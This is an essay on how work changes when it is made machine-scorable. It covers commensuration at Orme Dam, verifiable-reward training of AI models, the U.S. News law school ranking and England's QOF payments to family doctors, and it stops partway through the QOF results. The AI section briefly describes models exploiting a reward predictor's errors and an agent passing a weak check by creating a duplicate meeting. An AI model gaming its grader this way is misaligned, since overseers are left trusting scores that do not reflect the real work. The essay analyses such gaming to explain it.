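# How work changes when it is recast so that machines can score it

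## What it means to make work machine-scorable

Work is machine-scorable when a program can grade its result without a person judging each case. Most work does not start out in that form, so somebody has to choose a proxy, something countable that stands in for the quality people care about. A letter grade on a student essay is one example. In *The Limits of Data* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes giving each essay both a letter grade and several paragraphs of comments. He can fit the comments to what the student was trying to do, so a would-be journalist reads about the prose and a nursing student about how an ethical theory applies in practice. The grade records none of this, but a registrar can average it with forty others, and an admissions officer who has never met the student can use it.

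Work is machine-scorable when a formula or a program can assign the score, as with magazine rankings of law schools and automated tests of software. A letter grade, by contrast, still needs a teacher to assign it. Machine scoring takes so little effort that it can be applied to everything. Supporters expect it to be consistent, fast and less prone to favouritism, while critics expect people to do what the score counts and neglect the rest. Both can be right about the same job, and the change is hardest to see when people still call the job by its old name.

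### Putting unlike things on one scale

Sociologists call the underlying operation commensuration. Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, in their 1998 article *Commensuration as a Social Process*, define it as comparing different things according to a common metric, such as a price, grade or cost-benefit ratio. In their account, commensuration turns differences of kind into differences of amount and discards whatever doesn't affect the amount. They argue that every metric, good or bad, makes decisions manageable by discarding information this way.

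Espeland worked for a year as a social analyst on a federal study of Orme Dam, which the US Bureau of Reclamation had wanted to build in central Arizona for more than 40 years. The dam would have flooded most of the small reservation where the Yavapai people had lived since 1903. Espeland (1994) recounts in *Legally Mediated Identity* that the bureau's planners rated and weighted every social effect of each plan, then combined them into a single numerical "Social Well Being Account". They put moving the Yavapai off their land on the same scale as reducing floods and relocating some non-Indian residents.

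The model compared plans by the future each would bring about, which limited what it could include. Yavapai history, including a forced winter march in 1875 that killed many of them, was the same under every plan, so it could not count for or against any plan. Theodore Roosevelt's order creating the reservation had promised the Yavapai that nobody would force them from their land again. Breaking that promise would be wrong, but the wrongness was not a measurable future condition. One man asked Espeland, "Where in all these studies do they say 'You shouldn't break a promise?'" The procedure also had no formal way to show that some people would lose from the dam while others gained.

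The Yavapai considered their land incommensurable, meaning that no sum of money and no other land could express its value. Espeland uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's term "constitutive incommensurables" for cases where refusing to set a price is part of having the relationship at all. For example, someone who would name a price for a friend has misunderstood friendship. The Yavapai had difficulty explaining their refusal to people who worked with prices. Dobbin (1999), reviewing Espeland's later book *The Struggle for Water*, notes that the newer officials took "not for sale" as bargaining for more money.

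Philosophers also use "incommensurable" more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives Raz's example of a person choosing between equally successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equal in value, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be. Raz concludes that the careers are incommensurable. Donald Regan disagrees and argues that, for any two things described fully enough, either one is better or they are equal in value. Ruth Chang proposes a further relation, "on a par", for things that can be compared even though neither is better and they are not equal.

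A critic can object to a particular score without showing that the qualities it combines cannot be compared. Even if originality and rigour in an essay are comparable, a reader cannot tell from a B+ which of the two the essay had.

Much in the Orme case also favours formal comparison. For the first 30 years of planning, the bureau's reports did not mention the Yavapai. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 forced the bureau to consider them and to draw up alternatives to the dam, one of which the Interior Secretary chose in 1981. Espeland points out that the Act required comparison but not a common number. The bureau's planners added the number, partly because they wanted a procedure that would look rigorous and fair to courts and opponents.

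The historian Theodore Porter studies why offices want numbers so badly. He describes information as communication between people who do not know one another and so share no background. Nguyen illustrates the point with an example from Porter's book *Trust in Numbers*. A "hide" of land was once the amount that would support an average family. To measure it, an assessor had to know the soil, the fish in the river and what a drought year would do. Measuring an acre requires none of this knowledge, so a distant official can use the unit. Numbers pass easily between offices because somebody has already removed the local context.

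Porter sees some sense in what the offices do. In *Funny Numbers* (2012) he uses "thin prescription" to mean judging a person or institution by a few numbers, ideally one, and he says the practice arose as a guard against special pleading. For example, an experimenter whose trial finds that a treatment has no effect should not be able to argue afterwards that some patients shouldn't have counted.

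### Why AI adds to the pressure

Employers had reasons to prefer mechanical rules long before AI. The historian Lorraine Daston, whom Nguyen cites, argues that explicit step-by-step rules first spread as a way to replace trained specialists with cheaper workers. AI has strengthened the incentives to put work into a form that a machine can do and grade. These incentives make up automation pressure, much of which comes from how developers train models.

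In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and whatever scores the attempts is called the grader. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, a study from the Chinese company Baidu, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 responses to each of 512 prompts in every round, or 8,192 responses. A person spending one minute on each would need about 137 hours to grade a single round.

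Reinforcement learning from human feedback scores answers with a second model, trained to predict which ones people would prefer. The model being trained on those scores can learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards uses a fixed check instead. For a problem *x* and an answer *y*, the check returns *v*(*x*, *y*) = 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, and training raises the average of *v*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the work that suits this method: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games. It names only one remaining way to fail, which is that an answer can pass the check without being correct.

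*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) separates what a check returns, *v*, from the true correctness of an answer, *r\**(*x*, *y*), which nobody observes during training. Many checks are reliable in only one direction. A program that fails a sound unit test (a small automatic check of one behaviour) is wrong, so *v* = 0 implies *r\** = 0, but a program that passes may still be wrong in a way no test covers. Correctness is also only one of the separate qualities, or value dimensions, that make work good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, says verifiable rewards usually capture "only a narrow notion of quality" and recommends keeping human feedback for tasks that depend on taste or context.

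Buyers add to the pressure to make work machine-scorable. A company that pays for software per result has to agree with the seller beforehand on an event that both can count, whereas a company that pays a flat fee can decide later, by its own loose standards, whether the software was worth having. The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe revenue moving from selling software to selling outcomes. They also expect sellers to insure and guarantee those outcomes, and insurance too requires a definition of the insured event. They write that "any task that can be reduced to a metric can be industrialized," however prestigious the task used to be.

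Machine work also needs supervision. In a model by Catalini and colleagues, the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time, which does not get cheaper in the same way. The gap between what machines produce and what people can afford to check therefore widens. An MIT Sloan article on the paper gives the familiar example of software, where reviewers cannot read line by line as fast as machines now write, and "often, the code ships anyway."

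A manager in that position reads the score instead of the work. The economists worry about output that meets the measurable proxy but violates the unmeasured intent. Having another AI do the checking saves time, but they warn that the two systems may share blind spots. Their argument is a model of incentives, so it explains why a firm would accept the score. How often the score misleads has to be judged from the individual cases.

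### Verifier's law and the work done beforehand

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), turned the training incentive into a general rule. The easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He calls this verifier's law and breaks "easy to verify" into five conditions:

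1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. The check can rank solutions by degree, where a simpler one would only pass or fail them.

Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers proposed. He also observes that a benchmark failing the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. This weakens his evidence somewhat, because nearly all the well-known benchmarks were easy to verify to begin with, so they provide little evidence about tasks that are hard to verify. His proposed mechanism is more persuasive. A fast, clear check lets a model take many learning steps, each with plenty of signal.

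Only the fourth condition protects the purpose of the work. A grader can meet the other four and still train a model very efficiently towards the wrong thing. For some tasks, there is no gap between the score and the purpose. In one of Wei's examples, finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of unit size, the size is the whole point and a program can measure it. Wei also writes that building a website like Instagram takes engineers years, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works. The layperson can verify that the pages load and the photos appear, but can't tell from clicking around the site whether the next engineer will be able to repair the code.

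Wei also notes that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance. A competition math problem becomes trivial to mark once an answer key exists. Reading somebody's code for errors is tedious, but a program with good test cases can check any submission in moments. Preparation helps less with a task like "name a Dutch soccer player", because a checker with a list of famous players would still have to look up obscure ones.

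Preparing a task for machine scoring may turn it into a different task. Whoever writes the key or the tests decides what counts as success, and the grader then applies that decision thousands of times without anyone reconsidering it. For example, *UI-Mate* (2026), a system that operates software through its screens and menus, needed an instruction, a starting state, a finished state and a checking program for each training task. The program had to return 0 for the starting state and 1 for the finished state.

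A check can meet both requirements and still test for the wrong thing. If the instruction is to move a meeting to Friday, and the check only tests whether there is a meeting on Friday, an agent that creates a second meeting and leaves the old one in place would pass. The developers therefore added a separate stage to test whether each check captured the instruction or only matched the example solution, and to repair those that didn't capture it.

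Zhang and colleagues went further and changed the model's task. Creative writing has no answer key, so they trained the model to pick the better of two responses to a prompt, using an existing dataset that marked which was better. A simple rule can grade that choice. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way, with a small share of ordinary feedback training mixed in, scored an average of 3.29 points higher across seven open-ended benchmarks than the same model trained on a learned reward alone.

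The small share was included because the model's responses shrank to a fraction of their usual length when the team trained it on multiple choice alone. The rule for grading choices didn't measure length, and the researchers caught the problem because they were plotting length separately. Recasting the task therefore both improved and damaged the original skill in the same experiment, and repairing the damage depended on someone tracking a measure that wasn't part of the score.

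Making work machine-scorable does not require reducing it to one pass-or-fail number. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) argues that open-ended tasks have several kinds of success at once, and that evaluation should assess a response's validity, task completion and presentation separately. This preserves more information about the work, but requires a further decision when a response does well on one and badly on another.

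### Poor proxies, gaming and redefinition

People often describe every failure of measurement as gaming, and this hides differences that matter for what to do about it.

A poor proxy misleads even when everyone behaves honestly. For years the website Charity Navigator ranked charities largely by overhead ratio, which compares spending on outside goals with spending on the organisation itself. Nguyen imagines a charity that works on clean water. Its ratio improves when it hands out purification machines, but worsens when it hires an expert in waterborne bacteria or builds a database to see whether people still use the machines. The ratio therefore steers donors away from the more careful charity.

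Gaming means raising the score in ways that do not serve the work's purpose. Porter's example is the nineteenth-century asylum, whose directors competed on published cure rates. Samuel Woodward, superintendent of the asylum at Worcester, Massachusetts, calculated cures as a percentage of patients discharged and left out those who had died there. Directors also understood that moving a dying inmate to another institution in time would turn a death into a discharge. Neither practice helped any patient recover. The usual summary of such cases is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The law leaves open whether the people producing the number still know what it was for.

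In task redefinition they may not. An organisation comes to treat what the grader counts as the job itself. Porter says of the tests by which American authorities judge schools that their greatest impact has been to encourage schools to rebuild the curriculum around the content of the tests. He offers this as a judgement, without figures, but the distinction it brings out is clear enough. A teacher who alters answer sheets is gaming. A teacher who faithfully follows the new curriculum is evading nothing, because the school has changed what it asks for. If the school goes on calling the result "a good education", and nobody announced or decided the change, the redefinition is silent. (Nguyen has a related term, value capture, for individuals who take an institution's metric as their own deepest value.)

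A better measure can fix a poor proxy, and audits can catch gaming, but neither helps much when the goal itself has been redefined. An auditor who checks the work against the organisation's current goal will find that it matches. Only someone who remembers the earlier goal, or still holds it, can notice anything wrong.

Redefinition can also be open and sensible. The legal limit of 0.08% blood alcohol is a poor guide to whether a particular driver is impaired, since some drivers are impaired below it and others are unimpaired above it. Legislatures chose it because any officer with a breathalyser will get about the same result. The limit is in the statute, and drivers, police and courts all know that it replaces a judgement nobody could make consistently at the roadside.

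### Four questions for reading a case

The best evidence of what the work was for dates from before the grader was introduced: laws, contracts, training manuals, and complaints from people the work served badly. It often shows that the work had several purposes, and sometimes that people never agreed on them. Starting from an idealised past would make every change to scoring look like a loss. At Orme Dam, for example, the earlier work consisted of three decades of reports that left out the Yavapai.

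The scoring rule determines what the grader counts, including what goes into the denominator and which cases never reach the grader. The measure's label is a poor guide to this: Woodward's "cure rate" left out deaths, and a "cure rate" that included them would have ranked the same asylum differently.

A change in the score is weak evidence that the work itself has changed, for better or worse. American asylums reported curing 90% of their new patients at the height of the competition, and by the end of the century the overall rates at some of the largest institutions had fallen below 20%. But the two figures count different groups of patients, and the early ones were calculated in a flattering way, so the fall is weak evidence about whether the doctors had become worse. Stronger evidence comes from measuring something the grader ignores, as the Baidu team did with length, or from comparing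 places that adopted the score with places that did not.

*Did the people affected know?* The answer can differ between those who do the work, those who manage it and those who depend on it. The Yavapai saw at once what the bureau's scale left out and said so for years, but officials thought the Yavapai were haggling. In the asylums, even the people who compiled the figures took much longer to see the problem. Pliny Earle, head of the Northampton asylum in Massachusetts, exposed the inflated cure rates in his annual report for 1877. He admitted that he had not corrected for relapses either when he ran the Bloomingdale asylum in New York three decades earlier. One of his own patients had been admitted 59 times in 29 years and recorded as recovered 46 times.

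## Law schools and the U.S. News ranking

The superintendents of American asylums each calculated their own cure rates in the way that suited them, but law schools in the United States can't choose how they are ranked. Since about 1990, the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked them by its own formula, whether or not they cooperate. Sociologists began interviewing in the schools while many of the staff could still remember working without a ranking. In 2023, after a boycott, the magazine rewrote the formula, which gives some idea of how schools respond when different things begin to count.

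### How the formula works

In the years covered by the classic studies, the formula gave 40% of the weight to reputation, 25% to selectivity in admissions, 20% to graduates' success in finding work and 15% to faculty resources, according to VanZandt (2017) in *Review of Engines of anxiety*. Reputation came from surveys of academics and practising lawyers. Faculty resources included spending per student, the student-teacher ratio and the number of library books. Half of the selectivity score, or 12.5% of the total according to Higher Ed Dive, came from scores on the LSAT, an admission test scored from 120 to 180.

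These indicators come in different units, so U.S. News standardises each one: it measures how far a school lies above or below the average school, relative to the usual spread between schools. It then weights the results and adds them up, roughly as follows:

total = 0.40 × reputation + 0.25 × selectivity + 0.20 × placement + 0.15 × resources

Finally, it rescales the totals so that the top school has 100 and ranks the schools by score. A rank shows a school's place but not its distance from the next school. If fifteen schools in the middle of the list are within two points of one another, the last of them can pass the other fourteen by gaining slightly more than two points. A school with no close rival above it could gain the same amount and keep the same rank.

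Reputation had the largest weight but tends to change slowly, so much of the yearly change in schools' ranks came from items with less weight, such as a median test score or the jobs of a few graduates. VanZandt reports that trivial differences in admission or employment figures could have a huge effect on a school's rank.

### The interviews

Wendy Espeland, who had earlier studied Orme Dam, and her fellow sociologist Michael Sauder published their first major paper on the ranking, *Rankings and Reactivity*, in 2007. For their book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), they interviewed more than 200 law students, administrators, staff and faculty, and analysed school documents, statistics and online material. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification*, a conversation by Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder (2021), Espeland says the ranking appealed to her partly because it was fairly new, so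 people with long careers in the schools could describe them before and after it.

VanZandt, a law professor, points out that the sample included only 33 faculty members and that the sociologists interviewed people at first-tier schools twice as often as people at fourth-tier schools. Several schools told Espeland that the project was fantastic but that she couldn't study them. By contrast, *Rankings and Diversity* reports that the admissions directors Sauder and Espeland met at a recruiting event were eager to talk, and that many deeply resented the ranking. The interviews are therefore good evidence of the pressures staff felt and how they responded, but weaker evidence of how common each practice was.

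### Two ways a ranking changes what it ranks

Espeland and Sauder use the term reactivity for the way people and organisations change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. They explain it through two mechanisms in their 2007 paper.

The first is the self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Suppose two law schools are equally good, but an accident in the figures puts one of them ten places higher. Applicants with high test scores choose that school, which improves its selectivity. Top law firms screen applicants mainly by the rank of their school, and one employer told the sociologists that a school's reputation signals intelligence better than a student's grades do. Federal judges also consult the ranking when they hire clerks. The higher-ranked school's graduates therefore get better jobs, which improves its placement figures. After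 a few years, there is a real difference between the two schools in the figures used to rank them.

Espeland describes a "weird reversal of power." Applicants are among the least powerful people in legal education, but their choices affect next year's ranking, so deans have to attend to them more closely than before.

The other mechanism is commensuration, or putting unlike things on one scale. Some American law schools aimed to train lawyers for public service, and others to bring in people whom the profession had long kept out. U.S. News could have sorted the schools by type, but it applied one formula to all of them. In Espeland's words, schools with these missions "were punished for doing a good job in what they intended to do." The formula suited elite research schools best, so other schools had to become more like them or fall in the ranking.

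A common scale also makes every school compete with every other. Espeland notes that a dean may find a rival's tactic inappropriate or even repugnant and still fall in the ranking by refusing to copy it. She now thinks the 2007 paper underplayed the way numbers help to create what they measure. The ranking formula implied a definition of a law school, and schools organised themselves around that definition.

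### What changed inside the schools

The clearest change in spending was in scholarships. Sauder and Espeland told Good Authority, a politics website, that the ranking pushed schools toward giving aid for merit rather than need, as they tried to "buy" students who would raise their selectivity score. An applicant with a high LSAT score and wealthy parents might get a discount, while a poorer applicant with a lower score paid full price.

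The ranking also changed people's jobs, most visibly in the careers office. Many careers advisers had been unhappy as lawyers and took the job to help others find work they would like. They counselled students one at a time and kept up contacts with employers. After the ranking became influential, they spent much of their time tracking down graduates to find out who had jobs, and VanZandt compares them to private investigators. One adviser told the sociologists that her school had fired her the day before because it had dropped two places. Sauder has said that a change of one place isn't meaningful, although a change of ten may be.

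The change in the careers office's work comes close to what the previous section called silent redefinition. The office kept its name, but its staff were now judged by the employment rate. The change was silent for students who came in for advice, because they had no memory of the earlier job, but the advisers remembered it and disliked the new one.

Schools gamed the ranking in several ways. The formula counted the test scores of the entering full-time class, so a school could put low scorers in its part-time programme. It could also keep its first-year class small and fill the empty seats a year later with transfer students, whose test scores did not count. Some schools encouraged applications from people they intended to reject, because a higher number of rejections made the school look more selective. One administrator described a conflict between doing what was best for the student and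 improving the school's numbers.

The aims that became lower priorities were mostly ones the formula did not measure, such as training public defenders or supplying lawyers to a region that had too few. Schools also had more reason to reject applicants with modest test scores and other strengths, such as years of work before law school, because their scores could lower the median. According to Higher Ed Dive's summary of the book, the preference for high LSAT scores reduced the enrolment of Black and Latino students.

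The pressure on low scorers was uneven, though, because a median depends only on the middle of the class. The legal scholar Derek Muller, on his blog Excess of Democracy (2023), considers a hypothetical class with an LSAT score of 162 at the 75th percentile, 160 at the median and 150 at the 25th. The top half is tightly bunched, as it would be if the school had spent its scholarships on reaching a median of 160, while scores in the bottom half drop sharply. A school could fill those lower seats with low scorers without lowering its rank. Muller attributes a milder version of this pattern to a preference for applicants with low test scores but high college grades, which the ranking counts separately. Applicants whose strengths appeared in neither their scores nor their grades lost the most.

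### How much was the ranking's doing

U.S. News ranks every law school. The sociologists chose law partly because of this, but it left them no unranked law schools for comparison. Some of what they describe has other possible causes. Employers cared about a school's prestige long before a magazine published a list, and Sauder himself describes the ranking as a formal hierarchy that replaced an informal one. Careers offices would now have to trace their graduates even without the ranking, because the American Bar Association (ABA), which accredits law schools, requires detailed reports on graduates' jobs.

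Gaming is the easiest change to attribute to the ranking. A dean might have good reasons to run a part-time programme, but would have no good reason to move students into it according to their test scores unless only full-time students counted towards the ranking. The change in scholarships is nearly as clear, since staff explained that they were using the money to raise their schools' medians. The effect on Black and Latino enrolment is much harder to estimate from interviews, because admissions policy, tuition and the pool of applicants all changed during the same decades. VanZandt points out a larger omission, which is that the book has little on whether the ranking affected how much students learned. She calls this learning the main purpose of legal education.

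*The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings*, by law professors Frye and Ryan, is the most direct challenge to the self-fulfilling prophecy. Frye and Ryan used a decade of rankings and built a second list from the choices of students with the best grades and test scores. They then tested whether a school that rose or fell in the ranking enrolled a stronger or weaker class the following year, according to Bloomberg Government's *U.S. News Law School Rankings Aren't Useful Anymore to Applicants* (2024). They concluded that prospective students are "largely indifferent" to changes in rank and that schools could safely ignore them.

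The result is evidence against the idea that every small drop in rank drives away good students, but it is weaker evidence against the loop as a whole. An applicant may ignore a move from 21st to 24th and still prefer the 21st school to the 80th because of decades of prestige. A dean may also respond to a lost place by spending more on merit scholarships. The next class may then be as strong as the last, and the study would show no effect even though the ranking had changed how the school spent its money. Frye himself told Lat, in *Make Law School Rankings Great Again*, that applicants need to know about a school's prestige because it will affect their careers for a long time.

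U.S. News defends the ranking as a service to applicants. During the boycott, it argued in a full-page newspaper advertisement that students need reliable information as tuition rises, according to Tipping the Scales' *U.S. News Takes Aim at Top Law Schools Amidst Rankings Boycott*, which quotes the advertisement. The argument has some merit. An applicant from a family of lawyers could ask around about which schools led to jobs, but an applicant without such connections had to rely on brochures, and a school with poor results had no reason to include them. A national table gave both applicants the same comparison and made each school's position public.

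Applicants could learn little about teaching from a school's spending per student. The figure was also easy to manipulate, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, because schools did not report it to the ABA. Lat notes that since 2023 everything in the ranking except the reputation surveys has come from public data. Applicants can therefore now look up the job figures without the rank. U.S. News still sets the weights and doesn't disclose all of them. TaxProf Blog reports that schools' employment data cover 45 types of job and that U.S. News keeps secret how much credit each one earns.

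### The boycott and the new formula

A few schools refused to cooperate soon after the ranking began. U.S. News estimated their missing figures, and the schools dropped sharply, which discouraged other deans from refusing. Yale, which had always ranked first, was better placed than most to take the risk. It withdrew on 16 November 2022, calling the ranking "profoundly flawed", and Harvard withdrew the same day. By 19 November, six of the 14 leading schools had withdrawn, according to TaxProf Blog's *Updated U.S. News Law School Rankings Boycott Scorecard*. About 60 schools eventually joined the boycott.

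The schools complained that the formula penalised graduates who went into public-interest work or further study, that it left out diversity, and that it encouraged them to award aid based on test scores instead of need. U.S. News could still rank them using ABA data. But it depended on the schools for spending figures and answers to its reputation survey, so it had practical as well as principled reasons to change the formula.

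In January 2023 the magazine wrote to deans that it would stop counting spending per student, rely less on reputation, and treat fellowships that a school funds for its own graduates like other jobs. Lat, in *The New U.S. News Rankings*, and The Harvard Crimson give most of the old and new weights:

| Component | Before the boycott | From 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment ten months after graduation | 14% | 33% |
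| Passing the bar exam at the first attempt | 3% | 18% |
| Passing the bar exam eventually | not counted | 7% |
| Reputation among academics | 25% | 12.5% |
| LSAT and similar tests | 11.25% | 5% |
| College grades | 8.75% | 4% |
| Spending per student | counted | dropped |

The ranking now gives less weight to the students a school admits and more to what happens to them afterwards. Jobs and results on the bar exam, the test for a licence to practise, make up 58% of the score, up from 17% for the corresponding items. A graduate would probably consider this a better description of a good law school. The changes did not address every complaint. The Volokh Conspiracy reported that U.S. News said diversity, loan forgiveness and scholarships tied to LSAT scores would need more time.

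One admissions consultant told the Crimson that the schools had been able to "collectively bargain" over the metrics by withdrawing together. The change in how fellowships are counted gives this view some support. Yale pays for fellowships that let graduates do public-interest work, and the old formula counted those graduates for less than others with jobs. According to TaxProf Blog (2026), the 2026 edition gives full credit for a full-time, long-term fellowship if the role requires a law degree or a bar licence. The new rule removes a penalty on public service, but it also lets a school with enough money improve its employment rate by paying its own unemployed graduates. Readers can't distinguish the two uses by the score alone.

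Boycotting did the schools very little harm this time. Their average score in the survey of academics fell by 0.043 on a five-point scale, according to TaxProf Blog, while the average for other schools fell by less than 0.01.

### What schools have done since

The new ranking is less stable. Reputation used to keep schools' ranks steady, but employment and bar results vary from year to year, and schools' total scores are now closer together. U.S. News responded by averaging those results over two years, according to TaxProf Blog's *Did U.S. News Change Its Law School Rankings Methodology* (2024). In the 2026 edition, some schools still rose 22 places in a single year, as ABA Journal's *Stanford tops latest US News law school rankings* reports, and Yale lost first place for the first time. Before that edition came out, Muller projected that Yale would fall to about fifth, but he warned in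 TaxProf Blog's *Could Yale Really Drop to #5* (2026) that very slight errors in his employment estimates could make the projection wrong.

A school's rise over several years is hard to interpret for the same reason. Deese (2026), in *Texas A&M Law's rise turns Fort Worth into unlikely legal education boomtown*, reports that Texas A&M's law school went from 46th to 22nd in four years while it expanded its campus and attracted prominent faculty and donors. The school may well have improved, but the formula also changed during those four years. The Volokh Conspiracy describes the rankings before and after 2023 as effectively separate regimes.

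Admissions provide a better test of reactivity. LSAT scores and college grades together fell from 20% of the formula to 9%, so a school that had been pursuing higher medians to improve its rank should have put less effort into them. Muller examined the latest admissions figures, summarised in TaxProf Blog's *Impact of the Law School Applicant Surge on Discount Rates, Class Sizes* (2026). At most schools the median LSAT rose by only one or two percentile points. Scores at the 25th percentile, which the current formula does not use, rose faster. Muller thinks schools are strengthening the bottom of the class to improve employment and bar results. Schools responding to the new formula would do this, but so would schools that wanted their students to qualify.

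The number of applicants was also rising quickly, which complicates the comparison. A school with more strong applicants can replace its weakest admits regardless of the ranking. Alonso (2026), in *Latest Law School Data Shows Lowest Acceptance Rate Since 2006*, reports that only 65% of applicants in the 2024–25 cycle received an offer from any school, and that the share was lower for every racial group except white applicants. Muller's figures also show that schools chose different strategies, with some growing and others raising their medians or cutting their discounts.

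If Muller is right about the motive, the reform may have made schools less willing to admit the low scorers whom the old formula's critics wanted to protect, even though the new formula is closer to the purpose of legal education. Under the old formula, a school that had secured its median could admit low scorers to the rest of the class without losing places. Now each student who fails the bar exam or can't find a job lowers the school's score, so a cautious admissions office has a reason to avoid low scorers throughout the class. Nobody has yet separated this effect from that of the surge in applications.

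The deans whom Espeland and Sauder interviewed knew the U.S. News ranking was a poor guide to quality but felt they had to act on it anyway. In 2021, Sauder wondered whether deans were becoming less uncomfortable about this, because newer ones had never run a school without a ranking. Espeland had heard that candidates for dean now have to present a plan for the school's rank or reputation at their interviews. Neither had data on whether the newer deans think differently.

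In a 2026 survey by the test-preparation company Kaplan, 58% of admissions officers said the ranking had lost some of its prestige, up from 51% in 2023, according to Above the Law's *U.S. News Rankings Lose Prestige, Retain Iron Grip on Legal Academia's Soul* (2026). Even so, 157 of the 198 accredited schools answered the magazine's latest questionnaire. LSAT and grade medians also still appear in schools' advertising. *More Than Medians*, a 2026 post by the University at Buffalo's law school on how applicants can stand out, says that many schools will soon report record or near-record medians and that Buffalo is "no exception".

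## English family doctors paid by computer-extracted indicators

British family doctors negotiated the scheme that scores them, whereas no law school agreed to the *U.S. News* formula. Under this scheme, the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), the National Health Service (NHS) began paying general practices in April 2004 for their results on a long list of indicators. Most practices are small, doctor-owned businesses that provide publicly funded care under contract. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), a review of 30 studies, describes the original bargain as better care in return for higher practice income, which both sides thought necessary because morale was low and recruitment difficult.

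The first version of the scheme tied up to a quarter of a practice's income to 146 indicators, according to *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011). Seventy-six were clinical, and most of those rewarded a process, such as measuring blood pressure, while ten rewarded an intermediate outcome, such as bringing it under control. The other 70 indicators covered how the practice was organised and what patients thought of it.

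### From consultation to payment

One of the largest indicators today, worth up to 38 points, concerns high blood pressure. NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) defines it as the percentage of patients with hypertension, aged 79 or under and without moderate or severe frailty, whose last reading in the previous 12 months was 140/90 or less.

Suppose a practice nurse sees a 60-year-old patient with hypertension in February. The nurse measures a blood pressure of 138/86 and enters it in the electronic record, which stores it with the date under a standard clinical code. On 31 March, the end of the financial year, a national service searches the practice's records according to published rules. It looks for the diagnosis, the patient's age, any code for frailty and the last reading, and counts this patient as a success. A patient with no reading counts as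 a failure. A practice that used its own local codes would get no credit for giving the first patient the same care, because the search finds only standard codes.

The service then converts the percentage of successes into points:

points = (achievement − lower threshold) ÷ (upper threshold − lower threshold) × points available

This indicator's thresholds are 40% and 85%. If 560 of a practice's 800 eligible patients meet the target, its achievement is 70% and it earns (70 − 40) ÷ (85 − 40) × 38, or about 25.3 points. At the 2007 rate of £125 a point, that would be worth about £3,170 before adjustments for the size of the practice and how common the disease is among its patients. Each additional patient who meets the target adds about a tenth of a point until the practice reaches 85%.

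Lowering a patient's blood pressure from 180 to 145 may help the patient a great deal but earns no payment, while lowering it from 142 to 140 counts as a full success. A nurse who gets a reading of 143 may sensibly measure again, since readings often fall as a patient relaxes, but also has a reason to stop at the first reading of 140. Ho and colleagues cite, as an example of gaming, a study that found readings used for payment were systematically lower than those taken at other times of year, and were at the payment target.

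The scheme lets doctors use their judgement to exclude patients for whom a target is inappropriate, such as those who are terminally ill. In 2005–06 they excluded an average of 3% of patients from measurement indicators and 13% from treatment indicators, according to Doran and colleagues. Exclusions protect patients from pointless treatment, but they also shrink the denominator, so a practice can raise its percentage without treating any more patients.

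### How far Power's account of auditing fits

In *The Audit Society*, the accounting professor Michael Power argued that political demands for accountability had led organisations to formalise their performance and make it auditable. According to a summary by LSE, the London university where he works, governments increasingly relied on regulators and on organisations' own internal checks instead of directing services themselves. Organisations adopted quantitative measures so that outsiders could inspect them, and the measures changed how the organisations worked.

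In 2002–03, the records of 44% of patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) showed whether they smoked. Two years later, in the first year of the QOF, 93% did. Doran and colleagues found that five of the six largest improvements that year involved recording smoking status. They could not tell whether practices had started asking patients if they smoked or had started writing down the answer.

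But a practice also needs good records to look after its patients. A doctor who knows that a patient smokes can offer help with quitting, and a practice needs a list of its diabetic patients to invite them for eye screening. Many practices were already building such lists before 2004. Ho and colleagues also note that doctors widely accepted the indicators, which made them more than a way to satisfy auditors. However, in *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain*, Fleetcroft, Steel and colleagues (2012) found no relation between the size of each payment in the 2004 and 2006 versions and the number of lives it could be expected to save.

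Power (2021), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, argues that keeping an audit trail gives people the habit of producing auditable accounts, which helps auditing spread and persist. He adds that auditing does not inherently undermine the value of the work and may increase it. Researchers had to examine the care patients received to find out which happened in general practice.

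### Paid care improved, but it was already improving

Ho and colleagues pooled results from 11 of their 30 studies. For each indicator, they extended the trend from the years before a change in payment and compared it with what happened afterwards. The table gives the median difference from that trend in percentage points.

| Type of care | One year after payment began | Three years after payment began | Three years after payment stopped |
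|---|---|---|---|
| All indicators | +6.1 | +0.7 | −12.8 |
| Simple processes, such as recording blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −18.0 |
| Complex processes, such as diabetic eye screening | +24.3 | +10.1 | −46.1 |
| Intermediate outcomes, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 | −12.7 |
| Treatments and immunisations | +3.8 | +3.2 | −2.8 |

After one year, 74 of 83 indicators were above their old trend. By the third year, only 40 of the 72 that could still be assessed were above it.

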